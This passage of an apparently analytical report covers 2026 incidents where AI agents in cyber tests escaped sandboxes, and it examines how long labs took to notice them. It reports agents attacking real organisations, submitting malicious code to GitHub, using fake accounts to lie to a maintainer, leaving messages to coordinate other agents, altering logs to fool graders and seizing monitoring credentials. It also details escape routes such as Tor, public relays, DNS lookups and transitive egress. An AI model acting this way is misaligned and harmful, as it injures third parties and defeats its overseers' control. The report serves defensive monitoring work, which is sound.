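Two days later, Senator Blunt Rochester asked Meta for a time-stamped account of the incident (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked Meta to say by 7 September when and how it first detected the activity, when it notified the affected organisations and whether its staff had monitored the tests live. Her questions suggest that none of this was public at the time. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta noticed the activity within an hour or only checked its records after the other labs' disclosures.

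More is known about Google's timing. The three break-ins happened in May and Google knew about them in July, so detection took between 31 and 91 days. In one case the model guessed passwords until it got into a protected system, and in the other two it used credentials it found in a public repository. Willison writes that Google confirmed all this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The public learned of the break-ins at least seven weeks after the company did. It is unclear how Google found out.

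Google stayed silent on the grounds that its model had caused no harm and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the target was a real company. Stopping probably limited the damage. But under the grading used in this report, entering a protected system with a guessed password is already unauthorised access, and the owner may need to change that password whatever the intruder did next. The model's decision to stop also didn't alert Google, which learned of the matter at least a month after the model recognised a real target.

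The four labs' discoveries were probably connected. Google learned of its incidents in the same month that Anthropic did its review with Irregular's help, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed theirs within two weeks of that review. Irregular may have warned its other clients, or the labs may have begun checking after reading about each other's cases. Either way, the dates of discovery are weak evidence of how good each lab's own monitoring was.

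### The Tor alert at AISI

AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic had already halted its cyber tests but did not say so publicly until 30 July. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when testing earlier, weaker models, and it admits it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved.

The evaluation consisted of 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. The alert on 28 July was for data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. When the evaluation team looked through the agent's activity, they found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a platform where developers share and review software. AISI does not give the hour of the first harmful action, so the latency of roughly three days could be anywhere from about 54 to 84 hours.

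AISI detected the attack partly by luck. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. If GitHub had accepted its ordinary connections, the attack would have looked much like the traffic AISI had meant to allow. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself.

The alert also led staff to only one run. They found the others by going through all 122 runs over the following hours and days, using automated scans and expert reading. In total, they counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in a single run.

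Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs is 21%, much higher than the rate of 1 in 23,500 that Anthropic found in its first review. The two figures measure slightly different things, because AISI included failed attempts and Anthropic counted successful break-ins. Some of AISI's prompts also contained an error that made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, and the behaviour recurred in later tests. Järviniemi and colleagues tested Mythos 5 in 100 simulated scenarios where it could attack an uninvolved third party, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of attempts.

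Sampling transcripts would have worked far better here than at Anthropic. Ten of the 122 runs were affected, so someone who read 20 randomly chosen transcripts at the end of the evaluation would have had about an 85% chance of seeing at least one affected run. Reading a few each day might have revealed the problem before the Tor alert did, depending on how early the affected runs started.

The delay of two or three days gave agents time to build on each other's work. One agent left public messages on GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and followed these instructions.

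### Did outsiders object before the alert?

A maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, refused to accept the agent's code. AISI's public account does not date the refusal. Its technical report (INC-2026-07-28-01) gives more of the sequence, and Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from the report that shows the attack on a 34.5-hour timeline. After the agent submitted the code, another GitHub user warned publicly that it contained malware.

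The agent was still running at that point, and it denied the accusation. It planned to have a second fake account support it a few minutes later, so that the support would look independent. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent then quietly swapped the malicious code for a new version while claiming to have fixed an honest mistake.

AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert, so the public warning came either before the alert or less than an hour after it. It more likely came before, because the agent needed time to reply, bring in the second account and rewrite its code, and AISI's staff, who were examining its activity within minutes of the alert, are unlikely to have let it keep arguing for long. The maintainer's refusal probably came in the same period, but the published evidence does not establish whether it came before the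 alert.

If the 34.5 hours cover the whole run, AISI learned of the attack on this project less than a day and a half after it began. The longer latency of 54 to 84 hours is measured from the first unsanctioned action in any run.

Anyone who looked at the project's page could see the user's warning, but nothing there connected the accounts to AISI. AISI contacted GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August, and together they removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users involved. Some of those users may have waited up to a week to learn who had been trying to deceive them. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on containing misaligned agents, credits the maintainer and a cautious member of the public with preventing harm. AISI largely agrees, and writes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

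### Traces on public websites

Outsiders also uncovered activity by OpenAI agents that had controlled web access for research tasks during training. In September, four researchers reported that agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages by editing public wikis. The first test edits dated from 11 May. OpenAI published a notice about one of the wikis on 5 September, so detection could have taken up to 117 days. Three of the same researchers then reported that in May, OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby software.

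After these reports, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and found similar traces, including edits to test pages, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries. Willison dates the first edit to 12 May and the foundation's findings to early October, almost five months later. Much of this activity was minor, and a few odd edits to a test page would not alarm most site owners. OpenAI was better placed to see that the edits were part of something larger, because its own agents had made them.

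### How the delay varied with the boundary

| Case | Boundary | First outward harm | Lab's recognition | Detection latency | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Broken by agents | 10 July | 20 July | About 10 days | Agents attacked OpenAI itself |
| AISI | Open by design | 25 July | 28 July | 54–84 hours | Alert on Tor traffic |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | Open by mistake | January | August | 182–242 days | Collecting transcripts for METR |
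| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | Open by mistake | April | 24 July | 85–114 days | Search prompted by OpenAI's announcement |
| Google | Apparently open by mistake | May | July | 31–91 days | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Open by mistake | Unknown | By early August | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Open by mistake | Unknown | By 5 August | Unknown | Unknown |

Where the dates are known, harm went unnoticed longest when someone had left the connection open by mistake. This may be because an agent with no barrier to break through gives its lab few signs of trouble. It would fit equally well if labs monitor their own infrastructure more closely than environments built by others. OpenAI and AISI received alerts from systems that watched their own infrastructure, whereas the mistaken openings all occurred in environments built by Irregular. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular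 could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It's unclear from these incidents which explanation matters more, because no lab has reported a break-in through a connection left open by mistake in an environment it built itself.

An accidental opening in the evaluation environment should be the easiest of these faults to find, because it exists before the agent does anything. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic while it runs.

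## How do these delays compare with ordinary intrusions?

Companies also often take days or weeks to notice ordinary break-ins. Mandiant, a part of Google that investigates intrusions for other organisations, publishes some of the most detailed figures each year. In 2025 its median case went unnoticed for 14 days. By that standard AISI was quick, OpenAI was about average, and Anthropic and Google were slow. However, Mandiant measures a different delay, and the labs had evidence that most victims never get.

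### How Mandiant measures dwell time

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that the company spent more than 500,000 hours investigating in 2025. It reports the median dwell time in days, so a few intrusions lasting several years don't distort the result.

The delay depends heavily on how the victim found out. In 52% of cases the organisation found the first evidence itself, and the median dwell time was 9 days. In 34% an outsider such as the police or a security company told the victim, after a median of 25 days. In the other 14% the attacker did, typically with a ransom note, after a median of 7 days.

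In Mandiant's series, the median dwell time fell from 416 days in 2011 to 205 in 2014, 78 in 2018, 24 in 2020 and 10 in 2023. It then rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to spies and to North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities, both of whom try to stay hidden for a long time. The median for each group was 122 days. The median for organisations that found intruders themselves fell from 10 days to 9, while the median for cases reported by outsiders rose from 11 days to 25. The overall median can therefore rise because the mix of attackers has changed, even if defenders are as alert as before.

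Discovery times varied widely around the median. Victims discovered 41.5% of the 2025 intrusions within a week and another 20.1% within 30 days. A further 26.7% took one to six months to discover, and almost 12% took longer.

### The 2026 incidents on the same scale

| Delay | Length in days | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face notices OpenAI's agents | about 2 | Single incident, victim |
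| AISI notices its agents' attacks | 2–3.5 | Single incident, lab |
| Victims who find the intruder themselves | 9 | Mandiant median, 2025 |
| OpenAI learns of the attack on Hugging Face | about 10 | Single incident, lab |
| All investigated intrusions | 14 | Mandiant median, 2025 |
| Victims who learn from an outsider | 25 | Mandiant median, 2025 |
| Google learns of its three break-ins | 31–91 | Three incidents, lab |
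| Anthropic finds its April incident | 85–114 | Single incident, lab |
| Espionage | 122 | Mandiant median, 2025 |
| Anthropic finds the Opus 4.6 incident | 182–242 | Single incident, lab |

Anthropic took at least six months to discover the Opus 4.6 incident, which is long even compared with ordinary intrusions. About 88% of Mandiant's cases were discovered within six months.

Nine evaluation incidents have dates precise enough to put limits on the delay: OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, AISI's incident, three at Google and four at Anthropic. Some of the ranges are wide, but the median delay must lie between 31 and 91 days, which is at least twice Mandiant's median. The sample is small, though, and seven of the nine incidents took place in Irregular's environments.

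### Two clocks for one break-in

Dwell time ends when the victim notices the intrusion, whereas detection latency ends when the lab notices the harm its agent caused. Ordinary crime has no equivalent of the lab's delay, because the person who commits the crime already knows about it.

By Mandiant's method, the dwell time in Hugging Face's case was about two days, far below the 9-day median for victims who find an intruder themselves. OpenAI's ten days measure how long it was unaware of what its agents had done, and for more than six of those days the agents were no longer in Hugging Face's systems. Comparing OpenAI's ten days with Mandiant's 14 gives OpenAI credit for a result partly due to Hugging Face, because the agents might have stayed much longer if Hugging Face had not removed them.

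The fairest comparison for Anthropic's victims is with organisations that learned of an intrusion from an outsider. Anthropic sent its warnings on 27 July, so the victim of the April incident had gone between 88 and 117 days without knowing. Even the lower figure is three and a half times Mandiant's 25-day median for such organisations.

That comparison is also flawed, because Mandiant's definition counts only the time an attacker is present, and Anthropic's agents were gone once their runs ended. By that definition, the dwell time might be only a day or so, even though nobody noticed for months. By contrast, a spy who has gone undetected for 122 days may still be collecting information on the last day.

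### Which cases get counted

Mandiant can only measure the intrusions it investigates, so its median leaves out intrusions that nobody discovers and small ones that a company deals with alone. Including the first group would raise the median and including the second would probably lower it, so the median dwell time of all intrusions could be higher or lower than 14 days.

The list of lab incidents has the same gap. When a lab searches months of old transcripts at once, it also records delays of up to several months for break-ins that nobody had noticed and that would otherwise not appear in any statistics. Anthropic's figures look bad partly because it searched thoroughly and published what it found.

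Removing ransomware from Mandiant's data barely changes how quickly victims discovered intrusions. They discovered 40.5% of the remaining intrusions within a week, compared with 41.5% of all intrusions. Including ransomware could have made the comparison unfair to the labs, because ransomware criminals have to announce themselves to get paid, while an agent trying to pass a test has no such reason to reveal itself.

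The difference in years may matter more. Mandiant's latest figures cover 2025, which it does not consider the year in which AI directly caused breaches. The figures therefore mostly measure how long human intruders, sometimes helped by AI, went unnoticed.

### The evidence a lab has

A company under attack has to infer what the intruder did from traces, and skilled intruders try to leave few. Spies use the victim's own administrative tools, imitate legitimate software, delete files they no longer need and choose equipment that cannot run security software. The executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) reports that intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a hidden-access program, went undetected for an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they notice such an intruder, the record of how it got in is gone.

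The labs did not have this problem. They owned the machines the attacks came from, knew when each run started and kept transcripts of what the agents did. Anthropic still had the evidence of the January incident when it looked for it in August.

OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to hide their cheating by erasing or altering their outputs and message logs so that the automated grader would accept an answer. But they were very open about this in their reasoning, and none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately saw. There was little evidence that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers. A spy whose victim could read all of their plans would probably be detected in less than 122 days.

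Labs do have some disadvantages. A lab can see a request leave its network, but usually not what the request does on an outsider's server. There may also be tens of thousands of agents, and they are supposed to be attacking something. In this respect the closest match among Mandiant's cases may be the North Korean IT workers, because their employers hired them and gave them access, and much of what they do looks like the job. Several went unnoticed for more than a year.

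The resemblance helps explain why labs were slow, but it is a weak excuse. An employer has to discover that a fake IT worker is lying about who they are, whereas the labs knew exactly which systems were agents and could read what each agent had been thinking. With that much evidence, a lab should do better than the 9-day median for victims who find an intruder themselves. Among the incidents with usable dates, only AISI was certainly faster than that. Anthropic staff may have found their research model's attack as little as a day after it happened, but the published dates are too vague to tell.

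Detection is also much faster when someone is looking. Mandiant describes a company that suffered two intrusions through malicious downloads. In the first, the attackers stole customer data and deployed ransomware. While the company was still recovering, a second group got in, and defenders removed it within two hours. Mandiant attributes this speed to the security team's heightened vigilance after the first attack. OpenAI's announcement seems to have prompted similar vigilance at Anthropic.

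### How fast attackers move

A week's delay in detection matters more if the attacker can finish in an afternoon. Security Point Break's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) summarises Mandiant's findings as attackers moving faster and staying longer. These two trends describe different groups. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that criminals had become quicker to cause damage, while spies and fake employees had become better at staying hidden.

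The security company CrowdStrike measures how fast intruders move by their breakout time, which is the time between an intruder's first access and its move to another machine. Before that move, defenders may be able to end the intrusion by isolating one machine, but afterwards they have to find out where else the intruder has gone.

Mandiant measures how quickly one criminal group passes access to another. The first group breaks in, often through a fake software update or a malicious advertisement, and the second steals data or deploys ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

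The 22-second figure mostly shows that the groups now plan together, not that they do their damage that quickly. As Kutscher explains, the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, where it might once have advertised the access for sale. In one 2025 case that Mandiant investigated, about 70 minutes passed before the hand-off, and the second group did not start working by hand for about another 45 minutes. Even so, a security team that leaves a minor malware alert until the next day may find that a much more dangerous group has taken over.

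OpenAI's agents also passed access on quickly. Hugging Face credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after a Hugging Face server first disclosed confidential data.

The closest equivalent to a breakout time is also short, at under two hours. The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on 11 July, and by 17:58 they were running commands on several. This differs slightly from breakout, because the agents repeated the same attack on other servers, whereas an intruder who breaks out uses one machine to reach the next. According to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), the agents took 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from their first foothold to full control of the underlying machines.

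OpenAI reports that the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on a single worker, a server that processes datasets, to having administrator and machine-level access across several clusters. Hugging Face's timeline suggests they were faster, gaining administrator access to several clusters by 22:43, about six and a half hours after the first command. The two accounts probably use different end points. OpenAI's includes steps early on 12 July, when agents showed that they could change the clusters as well as read from them.

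These times are not clearly shorter than those of skilled criminals. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups frequently take administrative control within hours of getting in. Other evidence suggests that AI saves attackers a great deal of time. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) cites an investigation by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, into an intrusion where attackers did in under ten hours what investigators estimated would have taken people about two weeks. The size of the saving is uncertain because it depends on that estimate.

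The three-hour figure in Saxton (2026), *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin*, comes from an Anthropic report on people who misuse its models. Saxton is mainly concerned that government security teams still need weeks to deploy a new detection rule. The same Anthropic report describes an espionage campaign that lasted from March to August 2026, so attackers with AI do not necessarily finish quickly.

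The agents differed from human intruders more clearly in number than in speed. Hundreds of them could try many routes at the same time, while a human team would have had to choose which to try first.

### Why equal days do not mean equal harm

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions from the four and a half days of the campaign, an average of nearly three a minute. noze gives the number for each day, and OpenAI's chronology shows what the agents achieved.

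| Date (July 2026) | Recovered actions | Main results for the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 9, from 02:28 | 3,779 | Control of a customer's application on Modal |
| 10 | 1,135 | 14 working Hugging Face tokens |
| 11 | 7,677 | Hugging Face's secrets, commands on its servers, control of a production machine |
| 12 | 3,892 | Access to more clusters, private datasets |
| 13, until 14:14 | 1,130 | Source code |

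A detection delay that included 11 July was far more damaging than one of the same length that ended on the evening of 10 July. On 10 July, Hugging Face could have dealt with the problem mainly by cancelling 14 leaked tokens. A day later, it had intruders on its production servers with credentials for several internal services. By the end of 11 July, the agents had carried out 71% of the recovered actions.

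The number of actions is a crude measure of harm. The agents took 3,779 actions on 9 July, before they had entered any Hugging Face server, and on the quietest full day they got the tokens that let them write to the platform. The total is also incomplete, because Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face obtained the intruder's own logs, which few victims do, so a similar count would be hard to produce for most of Mandiant's cases.

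The agents' last recorded action came about three days and five hours after they confirmed that the Hugging Face tokens worked. Victims who find an intruder themselves take a median of 9 days, so OpenAI would have been too late to prevent any of the recorded actions even if it had matched that time. Halving its actual delay to five days would not have changed what the agents took from Hugging Face, but it would have given OpenAI a chance to stop the runs before agents attacked its own systems on 19 July.

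Anthropic's delays were much longer. Without the extra months, the victims could have replaced stolen credentials, checked for damage and repaired the weakness that had let the agent in sooner. The delays did not give the agents more time to attack, because each run had ended within days at most.

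## What can network and identity monitoring catch at the lab's boundary?

To harm an outsider, an agent has to send something from a machine that the lab or its contractor controls to one that neither controls. Network monitoring records that traffic. An agent that can't connect directly first has to take over an account or break out of a container, and identity and host monitoring cover that step. OpenAI's agents did this, but those in Anthropic's and AISI's incidents didn't need to, so only network records could have helped detect those incidents.

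### How egress monitoring works

Labs usually start with a firewall that blocks every outgoing connection from the sandbox, then add exceptions for the destinations a task needs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on shared clusters, lets an agent reach a service that looks up host names, a gateway that handles its tool requests and a short list of outside hosts, typically just the one that serves the model. The list identifies hosts by name because their numeric addresses change. Sandboxes usually get no outside access. If a task needs the internet, the agent needs approval, and the traffic goes through a proxy that inspects it.

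*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security setup for healthcare that gives each type of agent its own list and logs every connection the firewall blocks. Without the log, a block protects an outsider once, but nobody learns that the agent is looking for a way out. On the night of 9 July, OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent that was trying to reach the internet. The agent then got out through the package store, and the company's chronology lists no alert from the blocked attempt.

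Permitted traffic typically passes through a proxy, an intermediary that forwards and logs requests. Most web traffic is encrypted, which hides its contents but leaves much else visible.

| Record | What it reveals about encrypted traffic | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall log | Which machine tried to reach which address, when, and whether the firewall allowed it | The page and the contents |
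| Name lookups | Which site the agent was looking for | Connections straight to a numeric address |
| Ordinary proxy log | The site, the time and the amount of data in each direction | The page and the contents |
| Inspecting proxy log | The full request and the reply | Data the agent encrypted itself, and traffic that avoids the proxy |
| Traffic volumes | The size and rhythm of transfers | Their purpose |

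An inspecting proxy can read encrypted traffic because the lab installs its own certificate in the sandbox. The proxy decrypts each request, records it and encrypts it again before passing it on. It still can't read files that the agent encrypted beforehand, as one of OpenAI's agents did with a 16 MB archive.

A proxy logs only what agents send through it. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* that when its proxy failed, an internal OpenAI model wrote its own network code and tried to get out through Amazon's cloud services. To notice an attempt like that, a lab needs a firewall log that doesn't depend on the proxy.

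Traffic volumes are useful when a machine's normal behaviour is predictable. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI development, recommends comparing traffic with the expected types and amounts. It also recommends looking for beaconing, in which a machine checks in with an outside server at regular intervals. The program that OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face's servers checked in every five seconds. But the 731 MB file that the agents fetched through OpenAI's package store might not have stood out, because software packages can also be large.

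Some traffic patterns are suspicious regardless of what the traffic contains. Anonymity networks publish the addresses of most of their relays, so a lab can recognise connections to those relays. AISI discovered its incident this way. In a port sweep, one machine quickly tries many numbered entry points on other machines, which fills the connection log with short, mostly failed attempts. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets during a test that was meant to be offline. A simple count of the outside addresses it contacted would have been enough to trigger an alarm.

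### Accounts and machines inside the lab

Identity records cover logins, new accounts and permission changes. Control-plane records cover the management layer of a cloud platform, where administrators create machines, storage and network connections. Encryption doesn't prevent either kind of record, because the service that handles a request also logs it.

New administrator accounts on a package store are rare enough that a lab can alert staff to each one. The accounts that OpenAI's agents created on 26 June existed for almost nine days before responders found them. With an alert, the on-call staff who let the run continue on 27 June would have known about the takeover as well as the port scan.

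The use of stolen credentials is harder to spot, because the log shows a valid account doing something it has permission to do. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, recommends checking an account's behavior, such as whether it connects from a new place or reads many secrets in quick succession. OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets on 19 July. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also advises watching for machine accounts that act like an extremely fast and tireless person.

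OpenAI had given many research workloads the same login for the package store, so a log could show that the login was being used but not which of many thousands of agents was using it. OpenAI stopped giving the login to new workloads during the repairs of 5 and 6 July.

There is some evidence that network and identity monitoring can detect models' activity. When AISI had frontier models look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, its monitoring flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic from a test environment. This was a planned exercise, though, so staff knew an attack was coming.

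Host sensors are programs that record what happens on a machine, including which commands run and which files they open. They can record an agent's activity before encryption hides it. Changes of privilege, such as an ordinary program gaining full control of the machine, are perhaps the most useful events they record. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox, and the chronology again lists no alert.

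In a cyber evaluation, an agent may have to take control of its target to pass, so a sensor inside the target would raise an alarm in many successful runs. A sensor on the machine that runs the sandbox would avoid these alarms, because nothing in the task should change privileges there.

However, an agent that takes over that machine may be able to switch off the sensor. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, and OpenAI now advises organisations to prepare for direct attacks on their security controls. One precaution is to copy the records to another system immediately and raise an alarm if a sensor stops reporting.

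### How permitted connections lead outside

The central weakness of boundary monitoring is that an agent may be able to reach the internet through a server it is allowed to contact, which is called transitive egress. For example, the agent is allowed to contact a package store, which is allowed to fetch packages from public software registries. If the agent can make the store fetch an address the agent chooses, it has internet access even though its own machine never connects to the internet. The sandbox's log then contains only permitted connections to the store, and the log at the outer boundary contains only requests from a trusted server.

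A lab can still notice this by monitoring the package store as closely as it monitors the agents. The store should contact only a small, stable set of registries. The first outside site that OpenAI's agents reached after the repairs was a public bug tracker, at 00:06 on 8 July. An alert for any destination other than a registry would have come 32 hours before agents ran code in the Modal customer's application. Staff would then have had to match the store's incoming and outgoing requests to find the run responsible.

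Agents can extend the route further through public platforms. In May, OpenAI's agents used a separate web-access service to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting, then sent a web search through it. On OpenAI's side, the traffic appeared to be going to Hugging Face. In July, agents used the Modal customer's application as a relay and passed results through public sites for sharing text and files.

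Elastic notes that attackers who keep moving between public services rarely leave one address that defenders can block permanently. It recommends alerts when a machine contacts an unusual destination for the first time. These alerts should work well for a package store but badly for an agent that is supposed to browse the web, since almost every site it visits may be new.

An agent can also cause harm through a site on the approved list. *Caging the Agents* argues that its lists prevent agents from reaching arbitrary outside servers, and they do block direct connections. But the list for research agents includes GitHub, so it would have let AISI's agent connect to the site where it carried out its most serious attack.

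If web requests from a sandbox fail, a lab may still be wrong to call it offline, because domain name lookups can also carry data. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that the security company Check Point found that ChatGPT's sandbox for running code blocked web connections but allowed these lookups. Check Point demonstrated that it could use them to send data out and commands back in. OpenAI deployed a fix on 20 February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused the weakness.

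### Detecting harm in a sealed test

In a sealed test, the monitor can raise an alarm for every outside connection except the one the lab uses to run the model, so it doesn't have to analyze what the agent is doing.

This largely avoids the problem that Irregular describes, in which security tools flag the agents' permitted attacks along with the forbidden ones. In the scenario where agents attacked a real company, their instructions included the target's addresses on Irregular's internal network. The task was to attack those addresses and didn't include connecting to public ones, so a monitor could have distinguished the two by destination alone.

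For example, suppose OpenAI had set an alarm for any request through its repaired package store to an address outside the approved registries, whether or not the request succeeded.

1. At 12:56 on 6 July, three requests for outside addresses failed. The alarm would have gone off then, before OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.
2. At 00:06 on 8 July, 35 hours after the failed requests, agents reached the internet. This would have set off a second and more serious alarm.
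3. At 08:30 on 9 July, agents ran code in the Modal customer's application.

The first alarm would have given responders almost three days to find out which workload was sending the requests and why. It would also have warned them that something was already testing the repair. Some alarms would have been false, perhaps caused by mistyped package addresses, but checking a few of those is far better than missing an escape.

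### Detecting harm in a test with internet access

AISI let its agents use the internet to download tools, so a connection to GitHub was normal. An agent could read a project's code, create an account, submit malicious code and argue with the maintainer, and a firewall log would show only connections to GitHub. Willison was surprised that AISI used no network sandboxing, but a list of approved sites that included GitHub would not have prevented this attack.

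With an inspecting proxy, AISI could have let agents download freely but held any request to create an account, upload a file or post a message until a person approved it. The proxy would then have stopped the malicious code before the maintainer saw it. This rule would make the test somewhat less realistic, since a human attacker can upload and post too, but it would still serve the main reason AISI gave for allowing internet access.

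Some attacks would still get through because their requests look like ordinary page visits, and an agent may be able to smuggle data out in the address of a page it requests. The lab therefore still needs a monitor that judges whether requests are harmful, and the usefulness of that monitor depends heavily on how common harm is.

### Measured detection rates

Researchers have published little evidence on how well network monitoring catches agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to secure coding agents, lists only one paper under network egress control. That paper tested filters on the messages entering and leaving an agent and found that they greatly reduced successful attacks across hundreds of simulations. This result concerns prevention, so a lab can't use it to estimate how soon it would notice an attack that got through.

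Agent-Sentry, also covered in the survey, compares an agent's actions with those in past legitimate runs. In two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of the injections (hidden instructions that hijack an agent) that would otherwise have succeeded, and it let 95.1% of harmless runs continue. Its error rates can help estimate how much a fairly good monitor would have helped in the 2026 incidents, although it was not tracking harm to outsiders.

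At AISI, 10 of 122 runs involved unsanctioned actions. A monitor with Agent-Sentry's error rates would have flagged about nine of them, along with five or six harmless runs. Staff could easily have checked them all. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs contained a break-in. The same monitor would probably have flagged five or six of those and about 6,900 harmless runs, or roughly 1,200 false alarms for every break-in it caught.

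Anthropic's tests were supposed to be offline, so it could have used the much simpler check on where traffic goes. A lab that runs very large numbers of tests with open internet access can't use that check, so it needs a monitor with far fewer false alarms or a way to rank the alarms it gets.

A model's success in AISI's hacking tests is little evidence of whether a monitored network would have caught it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI intends to build defended versions with sensors on the machines and real-time response.

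The 2026 incidents are still the best evidence on detection delays, and they suggest that it matters a great deal which records trigger an alert.

### Automatic connectivity probes

A lab can look for open connections itself, rather than wait for an agent to find one, by using a connectivity probe. This small program runs in the agent's environment, with the agent's permissions, and tries to reach an outside server owned by the lab. If a message reaches the server, the sandbox is open. The probe can try web requests, name lookups and each shared service, both before the run and every few minutes during it.

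Nothing was blocking the connection in Irregular's environment, so a probe before the run would have succeeded on its first attempt and exposed the mistake before the agent did anything. If the connection had opened later, a probe every five minutes would have found it within five minutes, while the runs behind Anthropic's incidents involved at least ten hours of active work. Anthropic agrees that carefully checking all internet paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

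Someone also has to know whether a probe should be able to reach the internet. Anthropic traces the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which considers internet access critical for some realistic tests. If the people running a probe had believed that access was intended, a successful connection would not have worried them. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers.

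The checks have to be frequent, too. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires organisations to test whether data can leave a system, but lets them decide how often. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, so a weekly test could miss an evaluation. Irregular also wants to recheck the names of its fictional companies before each run, because somebody may have registered a matching domain since the last run. An automatic name lookup could do most of this rechecking.

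Probes are much less useful against an unknown software flaw, because they try only the routes their designers thought of and a capable agent can look for new ones. The three failed requests of 6 July were effectively a probe of OpenAI's repaired store, and the result on its own would have been reassuring. But the store had another flaw that OpenAI did not know about, and agents soon found it. In another case that OpenAI described in July, a model kept trying where earlier models had given up, took an hour to find a flaw in its sandbox, and used it to submit code to a public GitHub repository.

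To find unknown flaws, a lab needs a tester that can search for them. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model under test inspect the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. Staff closely supervise the test, which has no internet access and ideally runs inside a second sandbox. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes a larger exercise of this kind, in which the company's agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

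Searching a sandbox for flaws and finding none is only modest reassurance. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering a particular flaw per run, 100 test runs have about a 1% chance of revealing it, while an evaluation with 20,000 runs has an 86% chance. Anthropic recommends testing at length because evaluations can involve thousands of runs. Labs also have good reason to keep their network alarms on after a sandbox has passed its tests.

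### What the labs changed

OpenAI made the most drastic changes. On 20 July it first blocked all outgoing network access from workloads in the affected research environment, and it later removed the package store from that environment. Its new design restricts direct connections as well as routes through shared services and private links. The sandbox and the wider cluster have separate network controls, and workloads cannot change their own boundaries. According to SecurityWeek, the aim is to prevent one compromised workload from opening a path to the internet by itself.

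OpenAI is introducing common identity, network and control-plane monitoring across its research environments, along with more host sensors and automatic probes. These cover the records that could have revealed the June takeover. Their value will depend on whether alerts lead someone to stop a run, since the port-scan alert in June did not lead anyone to do so.

The August plan still gave agents some indirect access to the web. High-risk workloads could use a service with stored copies of web pages where they needed it, and other workloads could get permission to fetch live pages. This was safer than the old arrangement, but agents could still reach a shared service. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in October to end internet access for frontier models during training. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after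 security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools. It adds that the July incident had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

Anthropic had already started to tighten its own network in April, and its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. These changes could not have prevented the incidents in Irregular's environments. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to block outgoing traffic by default too, allowing only connections to the model's interface and keeping the access keys outside the sandbox. In Anthropic's own evaluations, a live classifier now blocks an action and alerts a person if a model unexpectedly gets internet access.

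Anthropic checked recent tests run in its own sandboxes and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had made use of, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Such mistakes are evidently not unique to Irregular, which strengthens the case for checking every environment automatically.

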